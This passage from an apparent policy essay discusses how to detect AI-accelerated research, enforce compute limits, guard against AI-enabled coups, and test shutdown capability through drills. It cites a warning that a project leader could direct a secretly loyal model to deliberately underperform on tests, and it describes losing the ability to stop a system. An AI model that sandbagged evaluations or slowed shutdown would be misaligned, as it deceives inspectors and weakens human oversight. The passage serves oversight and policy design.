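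The reply is convincing about motives but doesn't supply the missing red line. An agreement could set one, such as a limit on how much computing power a developer may use for automated AI research, with inspectors to check it. States would then respond to a broken rule instead of a guess about what a rival might be building. Threats of sabotage might be quite a good way to enforce such an agreement but a poor substitute for one.

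Deterrence would also do little about a coup at home. If a president or a chief executive used AI to take over a country without threatening its neighbours, foreign governments might not notice in time and might not want to risk a war over it. A government could also misuse domestic controls to slow every developer except one it favoured, as Chan and colleagues warn. Splitting the power to stop AI research between a regulator, the courts and the legislature would make this harder, but the decision would take longer.

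### How to tell which case holds

The gap in ability is a better sign of whether the leaders have sped up than the lag in months, which can stay at four months throughout the tenfold case. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 about 158 in April 2026, a rise of 32 points in 37 months. If followers stayed four months behind while the average gap grew from 8 points to more than 30, the leaders would almost certainly have sped up.

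Outsiders would see this too late if they could test only released models. For each leading model, developers could tell an independent body when staff first used it, when customers first could, and when another company first matched it. A growing delay between staff and customer access would show that companies were keeping more of their AI capability to themselves. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a model internally, since a model can speed up research for months before outsiders hear of it.

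Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a project's leader could tell a secretly loyal model to deliberately do badly on the tests. Inspectors could compare the scores with evidence that is harder to fake, such as how many chips a developer devotes to research and how quickly the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls. They would have reason to look more closely at a model that kept failing tests while its developer gave it more and more of the research.

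A shutdown is easier to test directly. A regulator could order the developer, without warning, to stop all automated research for an hour, and time how long the last copy takes to stop. In other drills, hospitals and banks could switch to their backup models for a day. If the research stopped within minutes and the hospitals coped, a government could credibly threaten to do the same in an emergency. If each year's drill took longer and was more disruptive than the last, people would be losing the ability to stop the system, even if it had never resisted.
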